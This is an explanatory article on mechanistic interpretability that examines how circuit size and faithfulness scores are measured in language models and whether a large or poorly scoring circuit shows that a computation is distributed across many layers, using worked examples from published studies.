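# Does a compact circuit indicate concentrated computation? Distributed and localised computation in large language models

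## What is a circuit, and how are its size and quality measured?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. In this field, a circuit is a small part of a language model that can produce a given behaviour when researchers switch off the rest. Readers often assume that a small circuit means the model does the computation in a few places, and that a poor circuit means the computation spreads across many layers.

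In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched four models for the circuit that makes a sentence like "The victim was examined by the" continue with a person rather than a thing. In Qwen 3 4B, a circuit containing 1.74% of the model's internal connections met their standard. In the other three models, it took between 7 and 13%. They describe the animacy circuits as larger and more distributed than the circuits known for other tasks. Their evidence also includes a map of which components mattered most, but the comparison depends largely on the percentages. Judging it therefore requires knowing what the percentages count and what the standard was.

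### The model as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Almost all current language models are transformers. Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model revises layer by layer. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Circuit researchers usually treat each head or MLP block as a basic unit, called a component.

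Components add to the vector and never overwrite it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update rule, which in slightly different letters is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is what that layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP block adds. The running total is called the residual stream.

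Since the stream is a sum, a component's input can be separated into the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the components before it. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, without relying on the layers between to pass it on. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers for this reason draw the network with connections between components in non-adjacent layers. In this drawing, called the computation graph, the nodes are components, and an edge links two components wherever the output of one enters the input of the other. A circuit is a subset of the nodes or edges that still links the input to the logits.

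Such graphs have far more edges than nodes. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most early circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, which makes 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the model 32,491 edges. This total counts one edge to each input from the starting vector and one from each earlier component. A head has three inputs (two determine where it draws information from, and the third determines what it copies), while each MLP block and the final logits have one. One per cent of the model's edges is therefore about 325. When Conmy and colleagues ran their search algorithm, ACDC, on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 edges, or 0.2%.

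Circuit size is normally the number of edges a circuit retains, or their share of all the edges in the model. *MechRL* (2026) uses the number. Some researchers instead keep whole components, or only some of the numbers in a component's output, and these have to be converted to edges. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and a quarter of a component's output as a quarter of each of those edges. None of these measures depends on which layers the edges connect, so three hundred edges that all end in layer 10 have the same size as three hundred edges spread over the whole depth of the model.

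### Switching parts off

Removing a component from a sum may stop the later layers from working as before, so researchers replace it with something else. They call the replacement an ablation, and three kinds are common.

Zero ablation replaces an attention head's output with zeros, which is crude because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant offset, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a task in which the model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found the results of zero ablation noisy and chose mean ablation instead, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. Those prompts used the same sentence templates with three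 unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name belongs in this position but not which name it was.

Interchange ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a single matched prompt that has a different correct answer. For example, the matched prompt could be the sentence above with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, where the answer is "John". This keeps the information the two prompts share and removes only what differs between them. Many papers call this resample ablation, and some use that term more loosely, to include matched prompts that have no correct answer. Advocates of the method like that the model really produces every inserted value on some input.

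The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a two-layer toy transformer that was compiled from a program, so its true workings were known. At each position, the model outputs the share of the preceding characters that are the letter x. One edge matters only because it carries each token's position to a later head. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. Interchange ablation preserves it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can omit the edge. The same model therefore has two correct circuits of different sizes for the same task. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on this model. The methods used interchange ablation but were graded against the zero-ablation circuit. All three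 seemed to fall short, but they scored perfectly when graded against the interchange-ablation circuit.

Researchers can ablate whole components or single edges. When they silence a head, every later component receives the altered output; when they silence an edge, only one does. Hanna and colleagues write the edge version as a rule for the input of each component v:

input of v = sum over edges u→v of [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ]

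The switch i is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the others, z(u) is the output of component u in the current run, and z′(u) is its output on the matched prompt. The model runs normally when every switch is 1, and behaves as if it had read the matched prompt when every switch is 0. Testing a 1% circuit is very close to the all-zero case, because 99 in 100 edges carry information from the matched prompt.

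### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the result, most papers use the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one ("Mary" minus "John"). Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured it by the plain gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's. Mueller and colleagues, like Hanna and colleagues, use a normalised ratio:

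f = (circuit − all ablated) / (model − all ablated)

If the intact model has an average logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model has 0.5, and the circuit has 3.3, then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. A circuit with f = 0 does no better than an empty one, and a circuit with f = 1 matches the intact model.

The choice of baseline affects the result. Under interchange ablation, ablating everything is the same as running the model on the matched prompt. If the rival answer is correct for that prompt, the baseline score will usually be well below zero. With a baseline of −4.0, the same circuit score of 3.3 gives 7.3 / 8.0, or 0.91.

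The value of f can fall outside the range 0 to 1. It is negative when the model performs worse with the circuit than with no circuit at all. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for this kind of work, reports negative values instead of rounding them up to zero, on the grounds that the sign is informative. Negative values are not rare. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a set of GPT-2 circuits for variants of IOI, each with 5% of the edges. When each circuit is tested on the variant it was meant for, faithfulness ranges from −0.85 to 0.40.

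A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, the circuit's are 2 on both, and the baseline is zero. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.5 = 0.80, but the average of the ratios is (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had scored 87% by the first method and scored substantially higher by the second. Ablating edges instead of components also raised the score, in one setting to a median well over 100%. Scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that an aggregate can mask failures on individual inputs. A circuit with f = 0.87 may reproduce 87% of the behaviour on most prompts, or it may overshoot on half of them and fail on the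 rest.

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit can do the task, and completeness measures whether it contains all the parts that the model uses for the task. A circuit can easily be faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical routes, C1 and C2, either of which is enough. If the logit difference is 4.0 with either route or both, and 0.5 with neither, then a circuit containing only C1 is perfectly faithful. Removing C1 from both the circuit and the model leaves an empty circuit, which scores 0.5, and a model that still has C2 and scores 4.0. The gap of 3.5 shows that the circuit was incomplete because it left out C2.

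Their formal criterion generalises this trick. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for any set of parts taken from C. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stays small for every possible K. With 26 heads in their IOI circuit there were far too many sets to try, so they sampled. Random sets, and sets made of one functional type of head, produced small gaps. A greedy search for the worst case produced a gap of 3.09, against a full-model score of 3.56. They report this openly as a test that their circuit fails.

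A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. Knocking out a single part can again be misleading. In the two-route model, removing one part of C1 from the circuit that contains both routes changes nothing, because C2 compensates. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part as needed if removing it makes a large difference after some other set of parts has been removed. Every part of C1 meets this criterion when C2 is removed first. Later authors use the word more loosely. *MechRL*, for example, uses "minimality" to mean the number of edges, which is simply the circuit's size.

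Most circuits in the literature have passed only a faithfulness test. Hanna and colleagues would like to prove that their circuits are complete, but they consider Wang and colleagues' test computationally demanding and do not know how to choose the knockouts. They add that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, whereas a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. A small faithful circuit shows that a few edges *can* carry the behaviour under a particular ablation. C1 in the toy model does this even though half of the computation happens outside it.

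### Ranking the edges

A model with 32,491 edges has too many possible subsets of edges to test them all, so researchers usually score each edge and keep the highest-scoring ones. The direct way to score an edge is to ablate it alone and measure how much the logit difference changes, which takes a separate run of the model for each edge. Attribution methods estimate this change from gradients.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, needs two forward runs and one backward run for the entire graph. The backward run gives, for each component v, the slope of the metric with respect to v's input: how fast the logit difference would move if that input moved a little. The estimate for an edge from u to v is then

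score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · slope at v

that is, the change in what the edge carries multiplied by the sensitivity of the output. This is the first-order approximation of calculus, and it fails where the slope misrepresents the road ahead. Suppose an edge carries the number 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the matched one, and that the logit difference rises one for one with this number up to 1 and stays flat beyond. Ablating the edge costs a full point. But at 3 the slope is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero and ranks it with the useless ones.

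EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, uses an existing remedy called integrated gradients. It runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' starting vectors, five in their experiments, and averages the slopes. If the number on the edge changes in proportion to the blend, the slopes are taken at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The first slope is 1 and the others are 0, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the estimate is still off, but the edge can again be considered for the circuit.

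Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG's were not. This was partly because EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the starting vectors to the first MLP block, and little else works without that edge. A reader who saw only the EAP circuits for this task would have found strong apparent support for the second inference, but would have been wrong about the cause. EAP-IG also has weaknesses. Like EAP, it scores each edge as if that edge alone were ablated, although the final test ablates thousands together. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off near 0.6, while circuits built by directly ablating one edge at a time soon passed 0.8.

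Some edges have a negative effect, pushing the model away from the right answer. Ranking edges by signed score removes these negative edges, so the remaining circuit performs better than a faithful copy of the model would. Hanna and colleagues therefore rank by absolute score, which keeps the strong ones.

### One size from a whole curve

With the edges in order, one can build a circuit of any size and measure f for each. Plotted against size, the results form the faithfulness curve. Here is an invented one, joined by straight lines:

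| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness f |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

The last value is 1.0 by construction, since a circuit with all the edges is the model.

Anyone who reports "the circuit" has chosen one point on such a curve. Some papers fix the quality and report the smallest size that attains it. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with f of at least 0.85, and Punzo and colleagues adopted the same threshold. The invented curve crosses 0.85 at 22.5% of the edges. With a threshold of 0.60, the reported size would be 10%, for the same model and ranking. Other papers fix the size and report the quality, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does at 5% of the edges. On the invented curve, that gives f = 0.30. A reader might well call the 22.5% circuit large and the 5% circuit poor, although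 both come from the same ranking of the same edges.

Studies that use the same threshold can still calculate the score differently. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the original prompts, corrupt everything outside the circuit, and normalise the overall performance. Punzo and colleagues report that they start from the matched prompts, patch the original activations into the circuit's edges, and average the ratio over pairs. Miller and colleagues observe that patching in this second direction lets the original signal leak through edges outside the circuit. The order of averaging also matters, as the two-prompt example showed. It is hard to say whether these differences raise or lower the animacy study's figures of 7 to 13%, but they mean that those figures are not quite comparable with the 1 to 2% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for.

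Even among circuits of the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness f is not always better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports runs of several discovery methods, 30 per task with 100 prompts each, and compares circuits of equal size from the same method. In some pairs, the more faithful circuit did worse on held-out prompts. For most tasks, the measure was how often the circuit's answer matched the intact model's. For one method, scored with zero ablation, the more faithful circuit in these misranked pairs did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Because that average covers only misranked pairs, it doesn't show how often faithfulness favours the worse circuit.

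### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare discovery methods without letting anyone's choice of size settle the outcome. Their benchmark covers four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and grade-school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It fixes the matched prompts in advance and keeps a private test set. A fifth model, trained to contain a known IOI circuit, provides a check against the truth. They also noticed that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help the model succeed and finding all the parts that affect what it does. They gave each aim its own score, with k for the share of edges kept:

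CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = area under |1 − f(k)|, for k from 0 to 1

CPR is the integrated circuit performance ratio, where higher is better, and CMD is the integrated circuit-model distance, where 0 is best. Both metrics were in common use by 2026. For example, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to compare its own method with EAP and EAP-IG.

For the invented curve, the CPR is the total area of three trapezoids. From 0 to 10% the average height is 0.3, which gives an area of 0.03. From 10 to 50% it is 1.0, which gives 0.40. From 50 to 100% it is 1.2, which gives 0.60. The CPR is therefore 1.03.

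The CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. The first stretch contributes 0.07. In the second stretch, the curve rises from 0.4 below the line to 0.4 above it, crossing it at 30% of the edges, which makes two triangles, each with an area of 0.04. The last stretch contributes 0.10, so the CMD is 0.25.

Circuits that matched the model's behaviour at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The invented circuits have a higher CPR even though their behaviour differs from the model's at nearly every size. Their curve lies below the line for perfect faithfulness by a total area of 0.11 and above it by 0.14. These areas partly cancel in CPR (1 − 0.11 + 0.14 = 1.03), whereas CMD adds them to give 0.25.

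Part of a model can score higher than the whole because some components lower the score. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 4.0 for the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the full model includes heads that lower the logit difference by 1.4, a circuit that keeps all the helpful parts and omits those heads scores 5.4, and f = 4.9 / 3.5 = 1.4. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that reliably write against the correct name, and they speculate that these help the model hedge its predictions. A circuit without such heads is a success for someone who wants the parts that produce the right answer, but it lacks part of the mechanism by which the model computes its answer, and leaving them out raises its CPR.

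*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark. In its results, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 for IOI in Gemma 2 2B, which means its circuits raised the logit difference above the all-ablated baseline by, on average, about three times as much as the full model did. The same method, task and model have a CMD of 0.04, which is close to perfect. These two scores cannot describe the same curve, because if the area under f is 3.20, the area between f and 1 is at least 2.20. They must come from different circuits, presumably because the edges were ranked by signed score for one and by absolute score for the other.

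The benchmark samples the curve at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges. Seven of these ten sizes are at or below 10%, but they cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis, while the stretch from 50 to 100% covers half. So if f stays between 0 and 1, a method that finds a perfect circuit at 0.1% of the edges can beat one that needs 10% by no more than about 0.1 on either score. Poor circuits also score better than one might expect. If f stays at 0 until half the edges are included and then rises in a straight line to 1, the CMD is 0.75, and the random circuits that Mueller and colleagues tried as a control scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

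## In what senses can a computation be concentrated or distributed?

Researchers use "distributed" to describe at least four properties of a computation, so they do not always mean that its circuit has many edges. The first is how many components the computation uses. The second is how far apart those components lie in the layers, which is the depth spread. The third is how many routes the model has to the answer, where a route is any set of components and edges that can produce the behaviour alone. A computation with several routes may survive the loss of a part. The fourth is how many neurons or directions the computation uses inside one component, which can range from a few to thousands.

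### Toy cases in GPT-2 small

A relay in GPT-2 small could use one head in each of the 12 layers, with each head slightly changing the previous head's output and passing it on. The relay would use only 12 of the model's 156 components, less than 8%, but it would run through every layer. If each head needs only one input, the relay would use 13 of the model's 32,491 edges, or 0.04%: one from the starting vectors to the first head, eleven between heads, and one to the logits.

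All twelve heads of layer 6 could instead work on the task, each reading the starting vectors and writing directly to the logits. This circuit also has 12 components, but they sit at the same depth and don't work in sequence, because heads in the same layer cannot feed each other. It has 24 edges, so measuring concentration by counting edges would rank the relay as more concentrated, even though the relay needs the whole depth of the model.

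Whether these twelve heads form one route or several depends on how their outputs combine. If the model's logit difference is 3.6 and each head adds 0.3, the twelve heads together form one route, and losing any head reduces the logit difference by a twelfth. If instead they feed the MLP block of the same layer, and that block produces the full 3.6 when even one of them signals, there are twelve routes, and any eleven heads can fail without reducing the logit difference.

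An MLP block counts as one component at one depth, however many of its neurons it uses. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 numbers, called neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its value. Suppose a block has to record a single yes or no. It could switch on one neuron or raise all 3,072 slightly in a fixed pattern. Ablating neurons one at a time would reveal the single neuron, but each ablation would have almost no effect if the block used the pattern. Yet the pattern is one direction in the space of neuron values, so counting directions would give one in both cases.

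| Imagined computation | Components | Edges | Layers | Routes | Room inside each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay, one head per layer | 12 | 13 | 12 | 1 | up to 64 directions per head |
| Twelve heads of layer 6, each adding a share | 12 | 24 | 1 | 1 | up to 64 directions per head |
| The same heads, any one of which triggers an MLP block | 13 | 25 | 1 | 12 | up to 64 directions per head, 3,072 neurons in the block |
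| One MLP block | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | up to 3,072 neurons |

Real models can contain relays too. Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, describe one that Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues found in a six-layer transformer with one head per layer. Brinkmann's team had trained the model to find the path from the root of a binary tree to a goal, given a list of the tree's connections. The first layer copies the name of each node's parent to that node's position. The head in each later layer then brings the next parent to the final position, so the model climbs from the goal towards the root one step per layer. The task requires this spread across layers because each step needs the result of the previous one. For paths too long for six layers, the model also works out other parts of the path in parallel, at token positions that carry no useful meaning of their own, and merges them at the end.

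### The IOI circuit, step by step

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues is the best-known example of a fairly small circuit that runs through most of the model. They found it by working backwards from the logits with path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the head's direct paths to a chosen receiver, and measured how much the logit difference fell. They first used the logits as the receiver, which identified the heads that write the answer, then used those heads as receivers, and continued in this way back to the early layers.

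The 26 heads fall into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, and layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Class | Heads |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

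Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit first detects that one name occurs twice. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", meaning they draw information from that position, and write a signal that the name has appeared before. The previous token and induction heads reach the same result in two steps. A previous token head copies information about "John" to the following word, "went". At the second "John", an induction head then attends to "went", because it now carries the information that "John" came just before it.

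The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) work at the last word, "to". On average, about half of their attention goes to the second "John", where the earlier heads have written signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on to the name movers. The name movers attend to names in the sentence and copy them. The signals steer them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors at name positions by the weights that determine what a name mover writes. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

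The S-inhibition heads carry two pieces of information, which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting outputs from prompts in which only one of the two had changed. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if it is intact and −1 if it points to the wrong name or place. Position therefore matters more than twice as much. One group of four heads carries both variables, so a count of heads is not a count of the things the model keeps track of.

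Of the remaining classes, the negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and the backup name movers take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out.

*InversionView* (2024) offers a partial check on these roles. The method trains a small decoder to generate other inputs that would give a head nearly the same output, and an experimenter then looks for what those inputs have in common. For name mover 9.9, they share the correct name. The method's results differ from Wang and colleagues' interpretation for heads 0.1, 0.10 and 5.9, which all belong to the stage that detects the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had already called 0.10 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention was spread over other words. The late part of the account therefore has stronger support than the early part.

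This circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position and include it only at the positions where the circuit uses it. The circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference (3.10 against 3.56), but they measured this with the MLP blocks left intact. Knocking out every MLP block after the first lowers the model's logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. Counting the twelve MLP blocks, the circuit has 38 of 156 components, or 24%.

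The heads occupy every layer except layer 1, although half of them are in the last three. Wang and colleagues also tried a 13-head version without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, and its heads still covered ten layers. The computation is serial, but its longest chain has only four heads, fewer than the number of layers suggests. The chain runs from a previous token head through an induction head and an S-inhibition head to a name mover head.

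The circuit seems to detect the repeated name by two routes, one through the duplicate token heads and one through the induction heads. The two groups write similar signals, but the circuit needs both to get near its normal score. Removing the three duplicate token heads from the circuit leaves a logit difference of 0.60, and removing the four induction heads leaves 0.97. These results are for the circuit running alone; in the whole model, other heads might make up some of the loss.

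### Induction in OLMo and Pythia: two heads or eleven?

Outside IOI, induction usually means continuing a repeated sequence. If A B appeared earlier and the text reaches A again, the model predicts B. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared the heads that do this in several models of about a billion parameters. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with a random pair A B among filler and a second A later on. For each head, Xu measured the attention from the second A to B, relative to a head that spreads its attention evenly. Xu then zero-ablated every head that scored above a threshold, lowering the threshold in steps.

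In OLMo 1B, removing two heads, in layers 2 and 4, cut accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%. Lowering the threshold to 10 removed more heads but did not reduce accuracy further. In Pythia 1B, removing three heads cut accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, removing six cut it to 0.05%, and removing eleven cut it to zero. Xu concludes that OLMo relies on two very sharp specialist heads, while Pythia distributes the same task over six or more.

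Comparing two heads with eleven exaggerates the contrast because the end points differ. OLMo went from 20 correct sequences to 1 at two heads. Pythia went from 81 to 5 at three heads, to 1 at six and to 0 at eleven, so its last five heads account for a single sequence. The comparison is two heads against three at a loss of about 95%, and two against six when one correct sequence remains. Pythia still comes out as more distributed, but by much less.

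Both models also do the task badly before any heads are removed, which makes the controls important. Xu removed random heads from the same layers, and in OLMo this raised accuracy from 1.00% to 2.20%, a larger change than removing the two specialists caused. For the eleven-head set in Pythia, nine random draws gave accuracies between 0.65% and 36.05%. One draw cut accuracy by 84%, and another made the model almost nine times as accurate. Xu looked for the cause of the large increase but couldn't find it. OLMo's random sets stayed between 0.75% and 1.95% in the same test, so the case for its two specialists is stronger than the case for Pythia's eleven heads.

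Even in OLMo, the two induction heads are only part of the computation. Removing nine previous token heads also reduced its induction accuracy to zero, and removing eight did the same in Pythia. Induction heads depend on previous token heads, as in the IOI circuit, but not all nine can provide input to the two induction heads, because the strongest of the nine is in layer 11, after both. Ablating the two induction heads located a bottleneck, a place where a small amount of damage stops the behaviour.

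Xu also trained an eight-layer, 51-million-parameter model several times from different random starting points to recall a code word given earlier in a story. In one of the trained models, removing four heads in layer 0 cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while at a later stage of training, removing all 32 heads in the last two layers only lowered it from 0.995 to 0.94. In another, removing four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27, and removing the same four layer-0 heads cut it to 0.25. With the same architecture and task, one model could do nearly all of the retrieval in its first layer, while the other needed heads in both the first layer and the last two. The early and late heads in the second model aren't backups for each other, since removing either group roughly halves the accuracy.

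### One edge or four: Q8 and D8

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) call one computation concentrated and another distributed, using thresholds they set in advance. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model, to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The rules come from two mathematical groups, Q8 and D8, each with eight elements. The two sets of rules differ only in how the hidden bit changes.

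To test whether later layers use the model's internal value for the current hidden bit, Shih and colleagues switched that value to the opposite bit by editing the residual stream at layer 12, at that bit's token position. They left the written token unchanged. The next bit followed from the edited state in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Their score is the share of answers that follow the edited state minus the share that follow the original one, on examples where the two differ. It was 0.595 in Q8 and 0.825 in D8.

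They then ablated 38 candidates one at a time to find the path by which the edit reaches the next answer. Most candidates were attention edges, which carry information from one token position to another within one layer. An attention edge could involve several heads and is a different unit from an edge in the computation graph. For a candidate to count as a single localised path, ablating it had to remove at least 80% of the score, and restoring it had to bring back at least 70% of what was lost. Ablating a control edge from the visible part could remove no more than 20%, and the model's ordinary predictions had to remain intact.

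In Q8, one edge in layer 22 passed. Ablating it reduced the score by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035, while ablating the next best candidate reduced it by 15%. The same edge was the strongest in D8, but ablating it reduced the score by only 24%. Shih and colleagues therefore used two samples of the data to choose four edges, in layers 19, 22, 23 and 25, and tested the same four on eight more samples. Ablating all four reduced the score by an average of 68.7% over the ten samples. This was below their 70% threshold for a strong distributed pathway, so they report the result as partial.

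The verdict for Q8 doesn't depend on the exact criterion, since 94% and 24% are both far from 80%, on opposite sides. "Distributed" is a relative term in D8, however, because the four edges lie within seven layers and two of them account for most of the effect. On the eight later samples, ablating all four lowered the score by 0.532. Leaving the layer-22 edge out of the ablation reduced this effect by 0.346, and leaving out the layer-23 edge reduced it by 0.258, compared with 0.039 and 0.021 for the other two. Ablating the layer-23 edge alone had lowered the score by only 0.069, and a search that tested only single edges would have ranked it last of the four.

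Nearly a third of the D8 score has no known path. Shih and colleagues also ablated 1,000 random sets of four attention edges, and the most damaging set lowered the score by 1.022, almost twice as much as their chosen set. A set can do damage by disrupting something unrelated, so they also rely on controls and restoration. Still, four other edges might carry more of the update than the published ones.

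Neither version can identify an edge on which ordinary behaviour wholly depends, because the criterion requires that behaviour to survive. With the layer-22 edge ablated in Q8 and no edit made, the model still predicted the next bit correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model must therefore get most of the information it uses for ordinary prediction by another route, while the edge is the path by which the *edit* takes effect.

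Shih and colleagues conclude that a variable can take up very few dimensions even when the model uses it through a spread-out path. They varied how many directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional residual stream they could edit at the chosen token. The edit reached its full effect with one direction in Q8 and two in D8. In D8, the direction with the most variation was the wrong one to edit, and the edit worked only once it included the second. The stored bit is therefore compact in both versions, although the D8 update depends on several edges.

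### What to measure

A count of components depends on whether the experimenter keeps parts or removes them. Wang and colleagues kept 26 heads and ablated the rest, showing what is enough, while Xu removed two heads, showing what the model cannot do without. In the toy relay, an experimenter has to keep all 12 heads for it to work but can break it by removing any one. In the other toy case, where any head of layer 6 can trigger the MLP block, keeping one head is enough, but stopping the signal requires removing all 12. A count is therefore informative only if reported with the kind of test, the ablation, the faithfulness reached and a list of what stayed switched on. Shares of edges such as those in the animacy study are also counts from tests that keep parts.

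Depth spread requires the layer of each part and, ideally, the size of its effect. One simple measure is the standard deviation of the layer number:

spread = √( sum over parts i of [ w(i) · (l(i) − L)² ] )

Here l(i) is the layer of part i, w(i) is its share of the total effect, and L is the weighted average layer. With equal weights, the relay scores 3.5 and the heads of layer 6 score 0. The 26 IOI heads score 3.3, almost as much as the relay. The longest chain has to be measured separately, by tracing which parts feed into which. It has four heads in IOI and twelve in the relay.

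To count routes, an experimenter has to ablate groups of parts as well as single ones. If two routes are redundant, like C1 and C2 in the completeness example, the score falls only when both are removed. Partial redundancy is common. In the first of Xu's small models, removing each of the four layer-0 heads on its own lowered accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, a total of 0.37. Removing all four together lowered it by 0.69, so the heads are partly redundant.

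Heads and edges are too coarse to measure how concentrated a computation is within a component. The experimenter can instead replace more and more neurons, or directions, until the effect matches that of replacing the component's whole output. Shih and colleagues did this for directions in the residual stream. The two counts can differ as much as they did in the yes-or-no example, which had 3,072 neurons and 1 direction, so anyone who claims that a component uses "few dimensions" has to specify which they are counting.

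## Does a poor circuit score show that the computation is spread across many layers?

When a search finds no small faithful circuit for a task, the model may use many parts, or a small circuit may exist that the experiment missed or scored badly. Readers often overlook the second possibility and conclude that the model uses many parts, and then that the computation runs through many layers.

To get from the low score to that conclusion, a reader needs six further premises:

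1. The search found the best circuit of its size, so no other small circuit would score better.
2. The ablation removed the information that the task depends on and did no other damage.
3. The model uses the same mechanism for all the prompts.
4. The score is stable, so another sample of prompts would give much the same number.
5. The experimenter divided the model into suitable parts.
6. A computation that uses many parts also uses many layers.

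Some studies, like the animacy study, fix the circuit's quality and report its size. Inferring from a large circuit that the computation is spread across many layers requires the same premises.

### Low scores in two published studies

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, draw a conclusion of this kind. They extracted circuits from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their parts are features, which are patterns in a layer's activations that a separately trained network, called a transcoder, picks out. They compared modular arithmetic (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113) with factual questions and two language benchmarks. WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. Their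 results for Llama 7B were:

| Task | Features in circuit | Edges in circuit | Circuit accuracy ÷ model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 198 | 3,412 | 0.87 |
| Factual questions | 312 | 4,891 | 0.85 |
| WinoGrande | 487 | 9,123 | 0.81 |
| HellaSwag | 734 | 18,456 | 0.74 |

They also grouped the features into clusters and compared the weight of edges inside clusters with that of edges between them. This ratio was 0.74 for factual questions, 0.65 for WinoGrande and 0.55 for HellaSwag. They think the larger, less clustered circuits reflect "the distributed nature of linguistic computation".

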